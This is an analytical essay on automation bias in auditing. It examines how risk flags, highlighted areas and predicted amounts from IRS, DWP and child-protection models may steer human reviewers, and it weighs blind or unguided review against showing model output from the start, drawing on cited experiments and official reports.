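# Automation bias in audits: how a model's output steers the people who check its cases

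## What auditors are shown before they open a case

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid when the available evidence, properly checked, would show that the aid is wrong. Researchers first described it in airline pilots. It now matters to auditors because many see a computer's assessment of a case before they examine the case themselves. Here, "auditor" means any professional who examines a case and records a finding, such as a financial auditor, a tax inspector or a benefit caseworker. "Model output" means any information about the case that comes from a statistical or AI system and is not in the case file.

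A model that has compared a tax return with every other return filed that year may flag a figure that an inspector with limited hours would have missed. But its output can also lead the inspector to the conclusion it suggests, whether or not that conclusion is right. Audit offices therefore have to decide what to show auditors and when, and the answer depends a good deal on the kind of output.

### One return, from filing to finding

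A self-employed caterer might claim a large deduction for the cost of a van on an individual income tax return. Several models at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, could process that return before an examiner sees it. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) reviewed these models in *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025).

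The agency can examine only a small percentage of returns, so it first has to choose its cases. Its established method, the Discriminant Index Function, scores each return for how promising an examination looks. The formula depends on the National Research Program, in which examiners examine a statistically representative sample of returns. If the caterer's score is low, probably nobody opens the return. If it is high, the return moves on, and an examiner who receives it and knows how the office picks its cases has reason to expect a problem before reading it.

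The IRS then decides whether to examine a return, which issues to examine and how, a step its manual calls classification (IRS, 2007). People used to classify individual returns by hand, but in 2017 the agency began developing a model to replace them. The model learns how the lines of a return usually relate to one another, such as how much van expense tends to accompany a given amount of catering income, and selects the three issues most worth examining. Managers told TIGTA that the change freed 14 human classifiers for examination work, which the managers expected to produce about $26.1 million a year in extra assessments. The three issues are recommendations, and the examiner and the examiner's manager can add to them or remove them.

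In March 2021, the IRS deployed the Line Anomaly Recommender for the returns of corporations with assets between $10 million and $250 million. It gives each line of a return a risk score and the whole return an overall score. Human classifiers review the results and make the high-risk returns available to examiners in the field.

Auditors could also see a predicted amount at this stage, meaning the model's estimate of the figure they are supposed to determine. TIGTA suggested that the IRS consider adding an algorithm for the potential additional tax to its selection models. If the estimate is used only to rank returns, it affects only which cases are chosen. If it also appears on the examiner's screen, it could influence the amount the examiner arrives at. Income matching already comes close to this, because the discrepancy it finds is a sum of money. Rotfleisch & Samulovitch's *How The IRS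 Uses Artificial Intelligence In U.S. Tax Audits* (2026), a law firm's guide for taxpayers, describes how the agency compares reported income with third-party data such as bank records and sends out a notice where the two disagree.

At the end the examiner closes the case and fills in a form that lists each adjustment and its amount. That is the finding.

So the caterer's examiner might receive three different kinds of output. A risk flag is a label or score indicating that a case is likely to contain an error or fraud, but not where. A highlighted area is a part of the case that the model marks as suspicious, such as an account, a line of a return or a region of an X-ray. A predicted amount gives the examiner a figure to expect. In practice these are mixed, and a list of three issues both flags the whole return and highlights three parts of it. But the differences affect what can go wrong.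 An examiner who follows a bad highlight wastes some time on the van but may still conclude that it is fine, whereas following a bad figure means recording the wrong answer.

### Five ways to misuse a model

Anchoring is the tendency for an estimate to shift toward a number seen beforehand. Suppose an examiner who saw only a caterer's records would disallow $4,000 of the van deduction. If the screen first shows the model's expected adjustment of $9,000, the examiner might disallow $6,000 instead. This can happen even if the examiner doesn't believe the $9,000 figure and sincerely reports having ignored it.

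In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, a philosophical study of the concept, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) count an examiner's error in following a wrong model as automation bias only if evidence within the examiner's reach contradicted the model. They also distinguish a weak form from a strong one. In the weak form, the examiner disallows a caterer's deduction because the model marked it, without opening the mileage log that would have justified it. In the strong form, the examiner reads the log and still disallows the deduction because the model marked it. Requiring examiners to open the log would deal with the weak form but might do nothing for the strong one.

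Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is accepting a wrong finding because the model suggested it, as when the examiner disallows the legitimate deduction for the van. An omission error is missing a problem because the model did not flag it. If the model lists the van, the home office and the business meals, and the examiner checks all three carefully but never asks about cash takings, the audit misses the unreported cash. Commission errors are more likely to be discovered, because a caterer has good reason to object to paying too much tax but not to point out income the audit missed.

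Under-reliance is the opposite error, in which the auditor gives correct model output less weight than its accuracy deserves. An examiner who has investigated two false alarms about home offices might dismiss a third alert that was correct. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research on "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen an algorithm err discount its advice even where it demonstrably outperforms human judgement. Any policy that makes auditors more suspicious of models risks increasing under-reliance.

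### The cockpit experiments

The usual story about the origin of automation bias involves an engine fire. In Jovchevski and colleagues' version, an automated checklist in a flight simulator wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of them did. Only 25% made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

The figures come from a simulation at a NASA research centre. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, had twelve crews from one major airline fly a short-haul trip of four legs. Some crews used a paper checklist, some used an electronic one on which they acknowledged each item by hand, and the rest used an electronic one that marked completed items automatically. On the last leg, the simulation included a bird strike just after take-off. A fire warning came on for nine seconds and both engines lost power. The right engine lost much more than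 the left, so shutting down the left one was the wrong choice. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, then examined how the crews had handled the shutdown.

Four of the twelve crews used each of the three checklists, so the famous 75% is three crews and the 25% is one. Five of the eight crews with electronic checklists made the error, including two of the four whose version was worked by hand. These numbers are too small to establish much. If four of the eight crews in the headline comparison would have picked the wrong engine with either checklist, randomly splitting the eight into two equal groups would produce a gap at least as wide as three against one nearly half the time.

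The original paper also drew a broader lesson than the retellings suggest. Mosier and colleagues compared crews working from a checklist with crews working from memory. They argued that memorising a procedure and automating its checklist both make the procedure more automatic, and so discourage crews from gathering information. They worried that crews using the electronic checklist would rely on it for the state of the aircraft instead of checking the aircraft itself. An auditor who works through the same tests every year, without a model, could make a similar mistake.

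The definition came a few years later, again from a study of pilots. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, described omission and commission errors that arise when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", relying on the cue instead of checking carefully themselves.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates performed a simplified flying task. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target, watch four gauges, and press a button at points along a route. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges never were. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students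 without it. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed these instructions 3.92 times on average, and only one student never followed any of them.

Yet the students with the aid did better overall, giving 88.67 correct responses out of 100, against 83.68 for those without it. The aid helped them a great deal when it was right, which more than made up for the harm when it was wrong. They also underestimated its accuracy, guessing that it gave correct instructions about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. An inflated belief about the aid's accuracy is therefore a poor explanation of what they did.

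It is uncertain how much of this carries over to auditing. The students had to react within seconds while holding a joystick steady, whereas an examiner has hours to review a file. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2017) that found automation bias in medical tasks people perform with nothing else competing for their attention, so the joystick probably doesn't fully explain the students' bias. The students also had gauges that were always right, while an examiner has to work from disorganized receipts. This makes it harder for the examiner to know when the model is wrong and for researchers to tell bias from reasonable deference. The cockpit research gives good reason to look for both kinds of error in audits, but it doesn't estimate how often auditors make them.

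### Steering by accident and on purpose

Model output may steer an auditor towards a wrong finding by accident. If Congress changes the rules on vehicle deductions, for example, a model built on last year's pattern can flag thousands of legitimate claims as anomalies. Engineers call this kind of change model drift, and TIGTA cites major tax law changes as an occasion to re-evaluate a model. Each examiner who accepts the error signs it as an official finding. Where few people check the output, the damage can be very large. Rotfleisch & Samulovitch cite Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used automated data matching to send wrongful debt notices to welfare recipients and ended in settlements of hundreds of millions of dollars.

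Someone can also steer auditors deliberately by setting the model, the threshold or the displayed figure to get a particular result. A manager who wants fewer findings against restaurants could raise the score at which a restaurant's return is flagged. A partner in an accounting firm who wants a client's books to pass could have the software display a small expected error. This kind of manipulation is attractive largely because the auditors who work from these screens may be honest and will sign their findings in good faith.

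When the IRS piloted a new model for selecting individual returns, the model was expected to yield more tax per hour of examination but also a higher no-change rate, the share of examinations that end with no adjustment. Choosing between the old model and the new one is a policy decision that affects what kinds of cases examiners see and how many compliant taxpayers are audited. That choice steers examiners, but it need not be improper. As of the inspector general's review, the IRS had not decided whether to deploy the new model.

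An office can catch either kind of steering only by comparing what auditors find with the model to what they find without it. TIGTA concluded that the IRS lacks sufficient processes to show that its models outperform the methods they replaced, and the division that runs the Line Anomaly Recommender had no specific data on the results of those examinations. Offices can make the comparison with control cases, which are chosen at random and mixed in with the model's selections. The National Research Program similarly provides a representative sample of examined returns. But the IRS manual now describes classification there as fully automated, so software selects the issues that examiners of the sample start from.

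### How common these systems are

The most recent official count of AI uses at a tax agency comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. It found 126 active uses at the IRS in June 2025, up from the 10 the agency had reported in August 2022. Part of the rise reflects late reporting, because the IRS had already started work on 43 of these systems by August 2022 but added them to its inventory only in 2023 or later. Still, 84 of the 126 began between June 2022 and June 2025, so most of the growth is real.

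Of the uses in the inventory, 43 fall under tax compliance and fraud detection, the group relevant to auditors, and 18 of these were in operation. In most of them, the system produces a risk score or a recommendation, and an official reviews it and decides whether to pursue an audit or investigation. GAO counted four more systems that help identify high-priority work, for instance by looking for risky returns, which the IRS had filed under operational efficiency. GAO also found that the inventory omitted tools for building criminal cases, which suggests that the true total is somewhat higher.

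Meanwhile, there are fewer people to review the output. Money (2026) reported that the IRS had lost nearly a third of its audit staff. Officials told GAO that fewer audits will mean fewer results for training and correcting the models.

All this describes one agency in one country. The inventory rules apply only to federal bodies, so the count leaves out private accounting firms and doesn't indicate how many financial auditors work from a model's list of suspicious entries. It also leaves out foreign governments, some of which use models to select claims for review, as the UK does in its benefits system.

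### Three views on when to show the output

To limit steering, an audit office can withhold model output in two ways. In an unguided review, the auditor may see the output only after examining the case and recording the findings. In a blind review, the auditor never sees the output and does not know whether a model selected the case.

One view is that offices should withhold the model's output at least until auditors have committed to their own finding, because nobody can reliably ignore a suggestion they have already seen. A second view is that offices should show the output from the start, because auditors who work without it will miss problems it would have helped them find. A third is that offices should give the model and the auditor different parts of the work, so that neither has to check the other's answers.

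## The case for an unguided or blind review

The argument for withholding model output is that auditors who see it before they open the file may lose some of their independence. A second check adds most when its errors are independent of the first check's, meaning that the second checker is no more likely to miss a problem because the first one missed it. If auditors lose some of that independence, the office still pays for two checks, but the second adds less.

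### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose a batch of files contains 100 errors. A model flags 80 of them, and the auditor checks and confirms all 80. The auditor can then improve on the model's result only by finding some of the 20 errors it missed. An auditor who reviews the files before seeing any flags, and finds 70% of those 20, adds 14 for a total of 94. An auditor who sees the flags first and checks the unflagged material less carefully might find only 40%, which adds 8 for a total of 88. The second audit misses 12 errors instead of 6, with the same model and an equally skilled auditor.

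If the model catches a share *m* of the errors and the auditor catches a share *q* of those the model misses, together they catch *m* + (1 − *m*)*q*. The auditor's overall skill doesn't appear in the formula. An auditor who could find 80 of 100 errors alone adds nothing if the model flags the same 80.

The numbers in the example are invented. In Skitka's flying experiment, *q* was about 59% for students with the automated aid and 97% for those without it. The gap may well be smaller for auditors, who have more time.

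The same reasoning applies to false findings. Say the model wrongly flags ten legitimate deductions, and the office disallows a deduction only if the auditor agrees. An auditor who judges all ten without seeing the model's output, and wrongly rejects one legitimate deduction in ten, would uphold one of the model's mistakes. If the same auditor saw the output and went along with it in half the cases, judging the rest independently, they would uphold five or six.

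Hiding the model's output cannot make the auditor's check fully independent of the model's, because subtle errors are hard for both and many models learn from auditors' past findings. Perhaps even an unguided auditor would find only 30% of what the model misses. Hiding the output is still worthwhile if seeing it first would lower *q* further, and by enough to justify the trouble.

An auditor who never sees the flags and finds 70% of errors everywhere finds 70 out of 100, far fewer than the 88 found by the auditor who relaxed. Anyone who wants to withhold the output therefore has to explain how the office will still benefit from the model. Unguided review shows the output late, while blind review uses the model only to choose cases.

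### Recording a finding before the reveal

An unguided review of the caterer's tax return would go as follows.

1. The examiner reads the whole file while the software hides the model's output.
2. The examiner records a finding and a level of confidence, such as "disallow $4,000 of the van deduction, 70% sure".
3. The software locks the record.
4. The software reveals the output, here a predicted adjustment of $9,000.
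5. The examiner can change the finding, but has to give a reason.
6. The office keeps both versions.

The lock is there because people who have seen an answer tend to misremember how close they were to it beforehand. The confidence level helps a supervisor interpret a change. Moving from $4,000 to $9,000 is unremarkable for an examiner who was unsure, but odd for one who was 95% sure and found no new evidence. The reason for a change should therefore point to something in the file, such as "the mileage log has two entries for the same trip, which I had missed", and not just "the model predicted $9,000".

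The most useful product of a blind review is probably the pair of findings it leaves, one recorded before the examiner sees the model's output and one after. When an appeal or a second examination later settles the right answer, the office can count how often the output moved examiners towards it and how often away from it. An office that shows the output from the start has only the final finding, so it cannot make that count. Experiments on the order of information have tested whether recording a first finding also protects the final judgement.

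Hiding the highlighted areas and the predicted amount does not make the review blind if the examiner knows that the office sends out only high-scoring returns. The examiner then knows that the return scored high before opening it.

### Precedents in auditing and forensic science

Financial auditors already do something similar with their clients' figures. International Standard on Auditing 520, *Analytical Procedures*, and its US counterpart AS 2305, *Substantive Analytical Procedures*, cover tests in which the auditor develops an expectation of an amount and compares it with the amount the client recorded. For example, a hotel with 80 rooms that are 70% full over the year at an average of £100 a night should have room revenue of about £2.04 million. Before comparing the figures, the auditor decides how large a difference to accept without further work, say £100,000. If the client's books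 show £2.6 million, the auditor has to investigate and cannot rely on the client's explanation alone.

The reasoning carries over well, but the practice is less strict than an unguided review. The standards require auditors to develop their own expectation, but do not require anyone to hide the client's figure while they do so, and an auditor will often have the ledger open. An expectation formed with the client's figure in view may not actually be independent.

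In forensic science, *Sequential Unmasking* (Krane, Ford and colleagues, 2008), a letter to the *Journal of Forensic Sciences*, proposed a fixed order of work for DNA analysts to reduce observer effects, the tendency to interpret data in line with what one expects to see. A crime-scene sample may contain DNA from several people, some of it degraded, and the analyst has to decide which faint signals are real. An analyst who has already seen the suspect's profile can resolve each doubtful signal toward a match without noticing. Under sequential unmasking, the analyst interprets the crime-scene sample and documents the interpretation before seeing the suspect's profile.

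*Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson, Meissner and colleagues, 2015) developed this into linear sequential unmasking, which also limits how far examiners may revise their first analysis after seeing the suspect's material. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, a review of bias in jurors, describes the same procedure and adds that examiners should document any change they make. Steps two to six of the unguided review nearly copy this procedure.

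In 2004 the FBI matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer who had nothing to do with the attack. The US Justice Department's inspector general found that examiners had used circular reasoning, letting Mayfield's known prints influence what they saw in the blurred one. According to *Biased and Biasing*, a 2025 review by the psychologist Itiel Dror, the FBI laboratory put more emphasis on a linear approach partly in response to that finding.

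A later version of the method also ranks the information that examiners need. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that experts start with the evidence itself, then take the rest in an order based on how biasing, objective and relevant each item is. An audit office could rank model output the same way. After the first finding is locked, the software might reveal the list of suspicious lines to show the examiner where to look, but withhold the predicted amount because it supplies an answer.

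The benefit of these procedures in a laboratory is less certain than they suggest. In their 2009 reply to comments, Krane and colleagues agreed that the field needed empirical research on observer effects in DNA work, but thought it foolish to assume in the meantime that there was no problem. Langenburg and colleagues published a study in 2014 on the size of the problem and the value of sequential unmasking. In *Do Observer Effects Matter?*, Koppl, Charlton and colleagues (2015) rejected its conclusions, partly because the scoring appeared subjective. Five of these eight critics had signed the original 2008 proposal, so they were not neutral, though that doesn't make them wrong.

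There is better evidence that a machine's score can change what people see. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, a 2025 experiment, participants compared a perpetrator's face with three candidates that a search had supposedly returned. Although the researchers assigned the similarity scores at random, participants judged a candidate to look more like the perpetrator when the score was high. All the candidates were innocent, but 74% of participants in this task picked one. That figure doesn't measure the score's effect, because some participants would no doubt have picked somebody without any score. The shift in perceived similarity is more telling, because it suggests that the score altered the comparison itself and not only the final choice.

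### Blind review of Universal Credit advances

The clearest official example of a blind review comes from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). Universal Credit is the country's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. New claimants wait weeks for the first payment and can ask for an advance, which they later repay. The department used to see every applicant in person first. After it opened online applications, the National Audit Office found some 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in about 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million, as Trendall (2026) recounts in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

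DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a record published in December 2025 under the government's transparency standard for algorithms, describes how the department screens advance requests for fraud. Since May 2022 a model has estimated the probability that each request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines the payment. The review is blind because the employee gets no risk rating, is not told that the model made the referral, and sees high-risk requests mixed with control cases. Without the control cases, employees could infer that every request they received was high-risk.

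DWP states that the model is around three times more effective at identifying fraud risk than a random control sample. The department's fairness assessment of the *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) gives the figure as 2.9. To calculate it, analysts combine random samples of requests that the model rated low-risk and high-risk "in equal proportions". They then compare the share of high-risk requests that staff confirm as fraud with the share in the combined sample.

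That calculation, taken literally, cannot produce 2.9. If staff confirm fraud in a share *h* of high-risk requests and a share *l* of low-risk ones, a sample split evenly between the two has a fraud rate of (*h* + *l*)/2. The ratio of *h* to that rate is 2*h*/(*h* + *l*), which cannot exceed 2. The department may have sampled the same fraction of each group, making the combined sample representative of all requests, or it may have reweighted the results. Either would allow a ratio of 2.9.

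Neither document gives the two rates behind the ratio, so the ratio doesn't show how many high-risk referrals were correct. If staff confirmed fraud in 1% of the comparison sample, they confirmed it in about 3% of high-risk requests, and about 97 of every 100 people the model referred eventually had their payments approved. If the comparison rate was 20%, most high-risk referrals were correct.

Even so, the threefold figure is better evidence than most such figures, because a visible flag can raise a hit rate by itself and these employees saw no flag. But it still measures agreement with staff rather than fraud. The department counts a high-risk request as a correct referral when an employee refuses to pay it, and employees make mistakes. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to Parliament, the department's most senior official acknowledges that it has no formal programme of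 random enquiries to measure how many advance requests are fraudulent (Schofield, 2025).

The model was also trained on older claims that a fraud investigator had already judged, according to DWP's redacted data protection assessment, which lists biases and mistakes in those data as a risk. If investigators used to overlook a certain kind of fraud, the model may have learned to overlook it too. Today's staff do similar work and may share the habit, and hiding the model's score from them would not correct it.

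But blind verdicts can expose a model's faults. The fairness assessment found that claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44, while their referrals were 0.58 times as likely to be correct. If employees had seen a high score beside each of those names, they might have refused more of the requests and made the model look right. They saw no scores, and the mismatch showed up in the statistics. The department then committed to retraining the model.

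The same statistics show the limit of what blinding can do for claimants. Non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely as UK nationals to be referred, and about equally likely to be refused once referred, so relative to their numbers they had legitimate requests held up more than twice as often. The employees who opened the files may have been perfectly fair, but the model had already selected which files they would open. A manager who wanted to put pressure on one group could do so through the threshold, without influencing any reviewer.

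### What campaigners learned and what stays secret

Outsiders took years to establish even the basic facts. In 2021 the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People published *Help us fight the DWP's secret benefits algorithm* to raise money for a legal challenge to a system it feared was singling out disabled people. In May 2025 the coalition closed the case and reported that caseworkers receive a random mix of high- and low-scoring cases and do not see the risk score. *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, by Foxglove, the legal campaign group that supported the challenge, gives the same account.

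The description fits the Advances model, but neither group names it, and Foxglove had earlier identified its target as a different system, the General Matching Service. Both groups concluded that the algorithm does not influence the outcome of a caseworker's review. That is a fair conclusion about the review itself, but the algorithm can still affect claimants because it helps determine who is reviewed.

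Researchers who relied on freedom of information requests also struggled to get information. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, Currie and Spring (2025) collected 51 requests about the department's fraud systems, of which the department had answered seven in full and 24 in part. The partial answers showed that the department sends caseworkers randomly selected cases that the model did not rate high-risk, without the caseworkers' knowledge. Some people obtained documents only by complaining to the information regulator, while others who asked for the same documents and did not complain got nothing.

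Trendall reports that the December 2025 record withholds 17 fields under an exemption for information that could hamper crime prevention. They include the scale of the model's use, its architecture, and nearly everything about its training data. The department says fraudsters could exploit the details. That is plausible for the list of inputs. It is harder to see how a fraudster would benefit from knowing what proportion of referrals are control cases, which is the number an outsider most needs to judge whether the review is blind.

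The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into possible discrimination and closed its inquiry in August 2026. The IMA said in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that classified information had satisfied it that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. It could not publish the details, so others have to take this on trust. A model can still refer one nationality more often than another if it uses other facts that tend to go with nationality, so the assurance doesn't explain the 2.27 figure.

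The department may soon have to decide whether to extend the design. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the department is testing a model to help choose existing claims for Targeted Case Reviews. A month earlier, in an answer published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department had described those reviews as checks on "claims at risk of being incorrect". A reviewer working from a queue of such claims has reason for suspicion before opening the first one, unless the reviewer knows that the queue also contains control cases.

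### What withholding costs

Reviewing control cases takes time that staff could use to find more fraud elsewhere. If high-risk cases yield three times as many findings as control cases, a team that splits its time equally between them finds a third less than a team that reviews only high-risk cases. With one control case in ten, it finds about 7% less, which many offices could accept. Reviews can also delay payment to claimants. High-risk requests that staff approved took a median of one day longer to pay than requests no fraud control had stopped. A control case presumably waits about as long, which matters to someone who has asked for an advance to buy food.

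The sums at stake may not be large either. Schofield put the model's direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from around 7,000 requests that staff rejected. An unguided review takes longer, because the examiner has to read the entire file instead of going straight to three suspicious lines. For an agency as short of audit staff as the IRS, that could mean far fewer examinations. Busy examiners may also learn to enter a token first finding and save their real work for after the reveal, which would make locking the first finding useless.

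Reviewers may also guess that the model selected a case. Employees at the department can read on the government's website that a model refers cases, and they know that most advances go through without review, so a request on their screen is there for a reason. The department's other fraud controls also refer requests, which helps to hide the source, but how well this works depends heavily on the mix of referrals. If only one referral in twenty were a control case, an employee who assumed that every case was suspicious would be right 95% of the time. An office can test for this by asking reviewers to guess which cases the model selected and checking whether they do better than chance, as researchers sometimes do with patients in blinded drug trials. The department's published documents mention no such test.

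The biggest drawback of blind review is probably that reviewers don't get the model's leads, and some frauds can't be seen in a single file. If forty applicants give the same bank account, each application may look ordinary, and the pattern appears only when they are compared. A blind reviewer who gets one of the forty could well approve it. The office could note in the file that the account appears on 39 other applications, and leave out the score. But someone has to choose which facts to add, and if the office adds only those that raised the score, reviewers will soon learn to read any added fact as a risk flag.

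## The case for showing the output from the start

People who want auditors to see the model's output from the start worry mainly about losses from problems that auditors miss without it. For example, a reviewer who hasn't seen the output might approve one of forty claims that share a bank account, and the money would go out even though no bad suggestion had misled the reviewer. They argue that auditors have too little time to find everything unaided, that models find things people miss, and that auditors do more harm by ignoring good output than by trusting bad output.

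The argument about time can hold even if seeing the flags first makes auditors less careful. In the earlier example, the total was 88 errors found instead of 94 when the auditor saw the flags first, but that auditor probably finishes sooner. If the flags save more than about 6% of the time spent on each file, and the files still waiting contain as many errors per file, the office will find more errors over a year. The waiting files may contain fewer errors, because an office that opens its most suspicious returns first will find less in the later ones. But they don't need to contain as many. If the flags save a quarter of the time, the extra files need only about a fifth as many errors per file as the first ones.

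### Red flags that auditors leave alone

Experimental evidence suggests that financial auditors fail to act on good output. In *Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism*, Li, Brazel and colleagues (2023) asked 173 senior auditors in the Netherlands, with 4.5 years of experience on average, to judge whether an invented client's sales figure was reasonable. Most received five charts, four of which were consistent with the client's reported growth. The fifth showed measures such as staff numbers and floor space falling sharply while sales rose, a pattern that earlier research had found at companies that committed fraud. In the scenario, the budget for the work was nearly spent and a filing deadline was close.

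Some auditors learned that a colleague had made the charts. Others helped develop the charts, but only in a limited sense. They wrote down what data they would use, read how much time they had supposedly spent on the work, and built one of the five charts, which did not contain the red flag. Then they received the same five charts as everyone else. In this group, 54% decided that the sales figure needed more testing, compared with 26% of those who had inherited the charts from a colleague. They were also more likely to raise the red flag with the client's management or their own manager (37% compared with 21%), but with only about 35 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance.

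The auditors who inherited the charts were about as likely as the others to report afterwards that they had noticed the inconsistency, but they had not pursued it. Li, Brazel and colleagues (2026) attribute this to a weaker sense of ownership, the feeling that a test is one's own and therefore one's responsibility.

The researchers also tested a simple remedy, a memo in which Sam described the hours spent collecting and checking the data. Auditors spent about two minutes on the page that contained it. NC State (2025), the university of one of the researchers, announced that 34% of auditors with the memo wanted more testing and called this "substantially better" than the result without it. But the figure without the memo was 26%, and the difference is not statistically significant. The stronger evidence for the memo is that 47% of those who received it raised the red flag with a manager or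 the client, compared with 21% of those who did not. The memo didn't make auditors more confident that the charts were reliable, so it probably worked in some way other than by increasing their trust.

One result weakens the case for citing this study as a reason to show auditors more. In a further group, who received the underlying figures without charts, 53% raised the red flag, compared with 21% of the auditors who inherited the charts. The group without charts spent 759 seconds on the data, while the auditors who had "developed" the charts spent 535 seconds and raised the flag about as often, allowing for chance. So the charts seem to have saved time without making auditors less vigilant, but only for auditors who felt some responsibility for them. A chart is also a weaker kind of output than a model's explicit warning. Nobody told these auditors that the fifth chart was suspicious, and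 a labelled risk flag might have been harder to ignore.

Auditors sometimes have good reason to neglect flags. Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) found in an experiment that practising auditors applied less professional scepticism to red flags from data tools when the tools produced more false positives. The remedy is a better model or a higher threshold for flagging.

### Evidence from a machine

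Auditors may also give a finding less weight because a machine produced it. In an experiment by Commerford, Dennis, Joe and Ulla, auditors received evidence that contradicted a client's estimate. They proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from their firm's AI system than when the same evidence came from a human specialist.

Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, looked for conditions that would close that gap. They gave 98 audit managers a case about an insurer's reserve, the sum it sets aside for future claims. The audit firm's evidence suggested the reserve was $28 million too low, enough to matter for the accounts, because the client's managers and the firm's specialist disagreed about future losses. Half the participants believed the specialist was a person, and half believed it was an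 AI system. Within each half, some read a brief outline of the specialist's methods and assumptions, and others read a fuller account. Each participant then proposed an adjustment to the reserve.

With the brief outline, participants proposed smaller adjustments when the specialist was an AI system than when it was a human. With the fuller account the gap disappeared, partly because they relied more on the system and partly because they relied less on the human. If auditors trust a human expert less once they know how the expert reached the answer, they were probably trusting the human too much before, and undue distrust of the AI explains only part of the original gap.

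The case also had no right answer, so a larger adjustment shows that an auditor gave the specialist's evidence more weight, but not that the auditor was more accurate. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the source of a figure affects how much weight auditors give it, and weaker evidence that they lose accuracy by discounting AI. However, a smaller adjustment leaves the auditor closer to the client's own figure, and the client has an interest in the result.

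### A risk score for child protection teams

Testing whether showing a model's output improves results requires outcomes that don't depend on the judgement of the people who saw the output. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with such outcomes in a large Colorado county. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children reported as possible victims of abuse or neglect.

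Teams of about six social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate, and chose roughly 30% of them. Someone first read out the hotline's record of the allegation, and then one member, usually the supervisor, looked up the family in the tool. For a randomly chosen group of families, the tool displayed a score from 1 to 20 for each child, based on the predicted chance that the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. A score of 20 corresponded to a chance of about 48%. For the other families, the tool showed no score. Teams could disregard the scores, but they wrote them down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see them.

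Children whose teams could not see a score averaged 0.166 hospital admissions involving an injury during the follow-up period. The average was 21% lower among children whose teams could see one. If the tool had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was also 0.05 standard deviations lower among these children, a difference that chance would produce just under 5% of the time. Both results favour the tool, but neither is conclusive.

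These estimates cover all the children in the trial. Grimon and Mills report larger falls in their abstract and introduction, of 29% in injuries and 0.06 in the index. The 0.06 figure matches their result for children referred in the first year of the trial, whom they could follow for longer. They had not registered in advance that they would restrict the analysis to those children, so the full sample is the better guide.

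The researchers also corrected two earlier results. Previous versions of the paper reported strong statistical evidence that the tool narrowed differences in harm between demographic groups, but that evidence came from a misused statistics command. The estimated reductions are still large, at 50% to 80%, but not statistically distinguishable from zero. An early draft found that teams with the tool became slightly less inclined to investigate high-scoring children. That result disappeared when the researchers removed 544 children whose cases had gone to overflow meetings where nobody used the tool.

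In September 2022, the researchers registered the hospital outcomes in detail in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans for randomised trials. The trial had ended six months earlier, but they had only just received the codebooks for the hospital records. Registering the outcomes at that point still limits their freedom to pick favourable ones, but their main result comes from a combined index that they chose later.

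The teams investigated about as many families as before and did not investigate high-scoring children more often, so they were not simply following the score. The benefit seems to have come from choosing different families among those with the same score. Among children the teams decided not to investigate, later harm was lower when a score had been available, which suggests that the teams missed fewer children in danger. Investigators also found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%. They did not normally see the score, so it is unlikely to have led them to look harder.

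Grimon and Mills think the score freed the teams to focus on information the model lacked. The model used a family's past records but not the current allegation, and workers knew this. In the teams' notes, words about siblings and custody became more common by 4.1 percentage points, and words about timing, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", by 4.3 points. Both changes fit the explanation, but they are weak evidence for it. The first falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, and a team discussing a score based on family history would write "prior" more often even if its reasoning had not changed.

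A second trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), gives some support to the general result. It covered 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual case records. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Decisions did move with the score in this trial, so a score can also help when it is used differently from how the Colorado teams used it.

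The Colorado trial is closest to the stage of an audit at which staff choose which returns to examine. The teams that chose which cases to investigate saw the score, but only after hearing the allegation. The people who then investigated and recorded their findings worked without it, much as blind reviewers do. The trial therefore supports showing a score to the people who select cases, and an office can do that while hiding it from the people who examine them. Because the teams barely changed how often they chose to investigate high-scoring children, the trial doesn't show what would happen in an office where people tend to do what the model suggests.

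### Mammograms with marks on them

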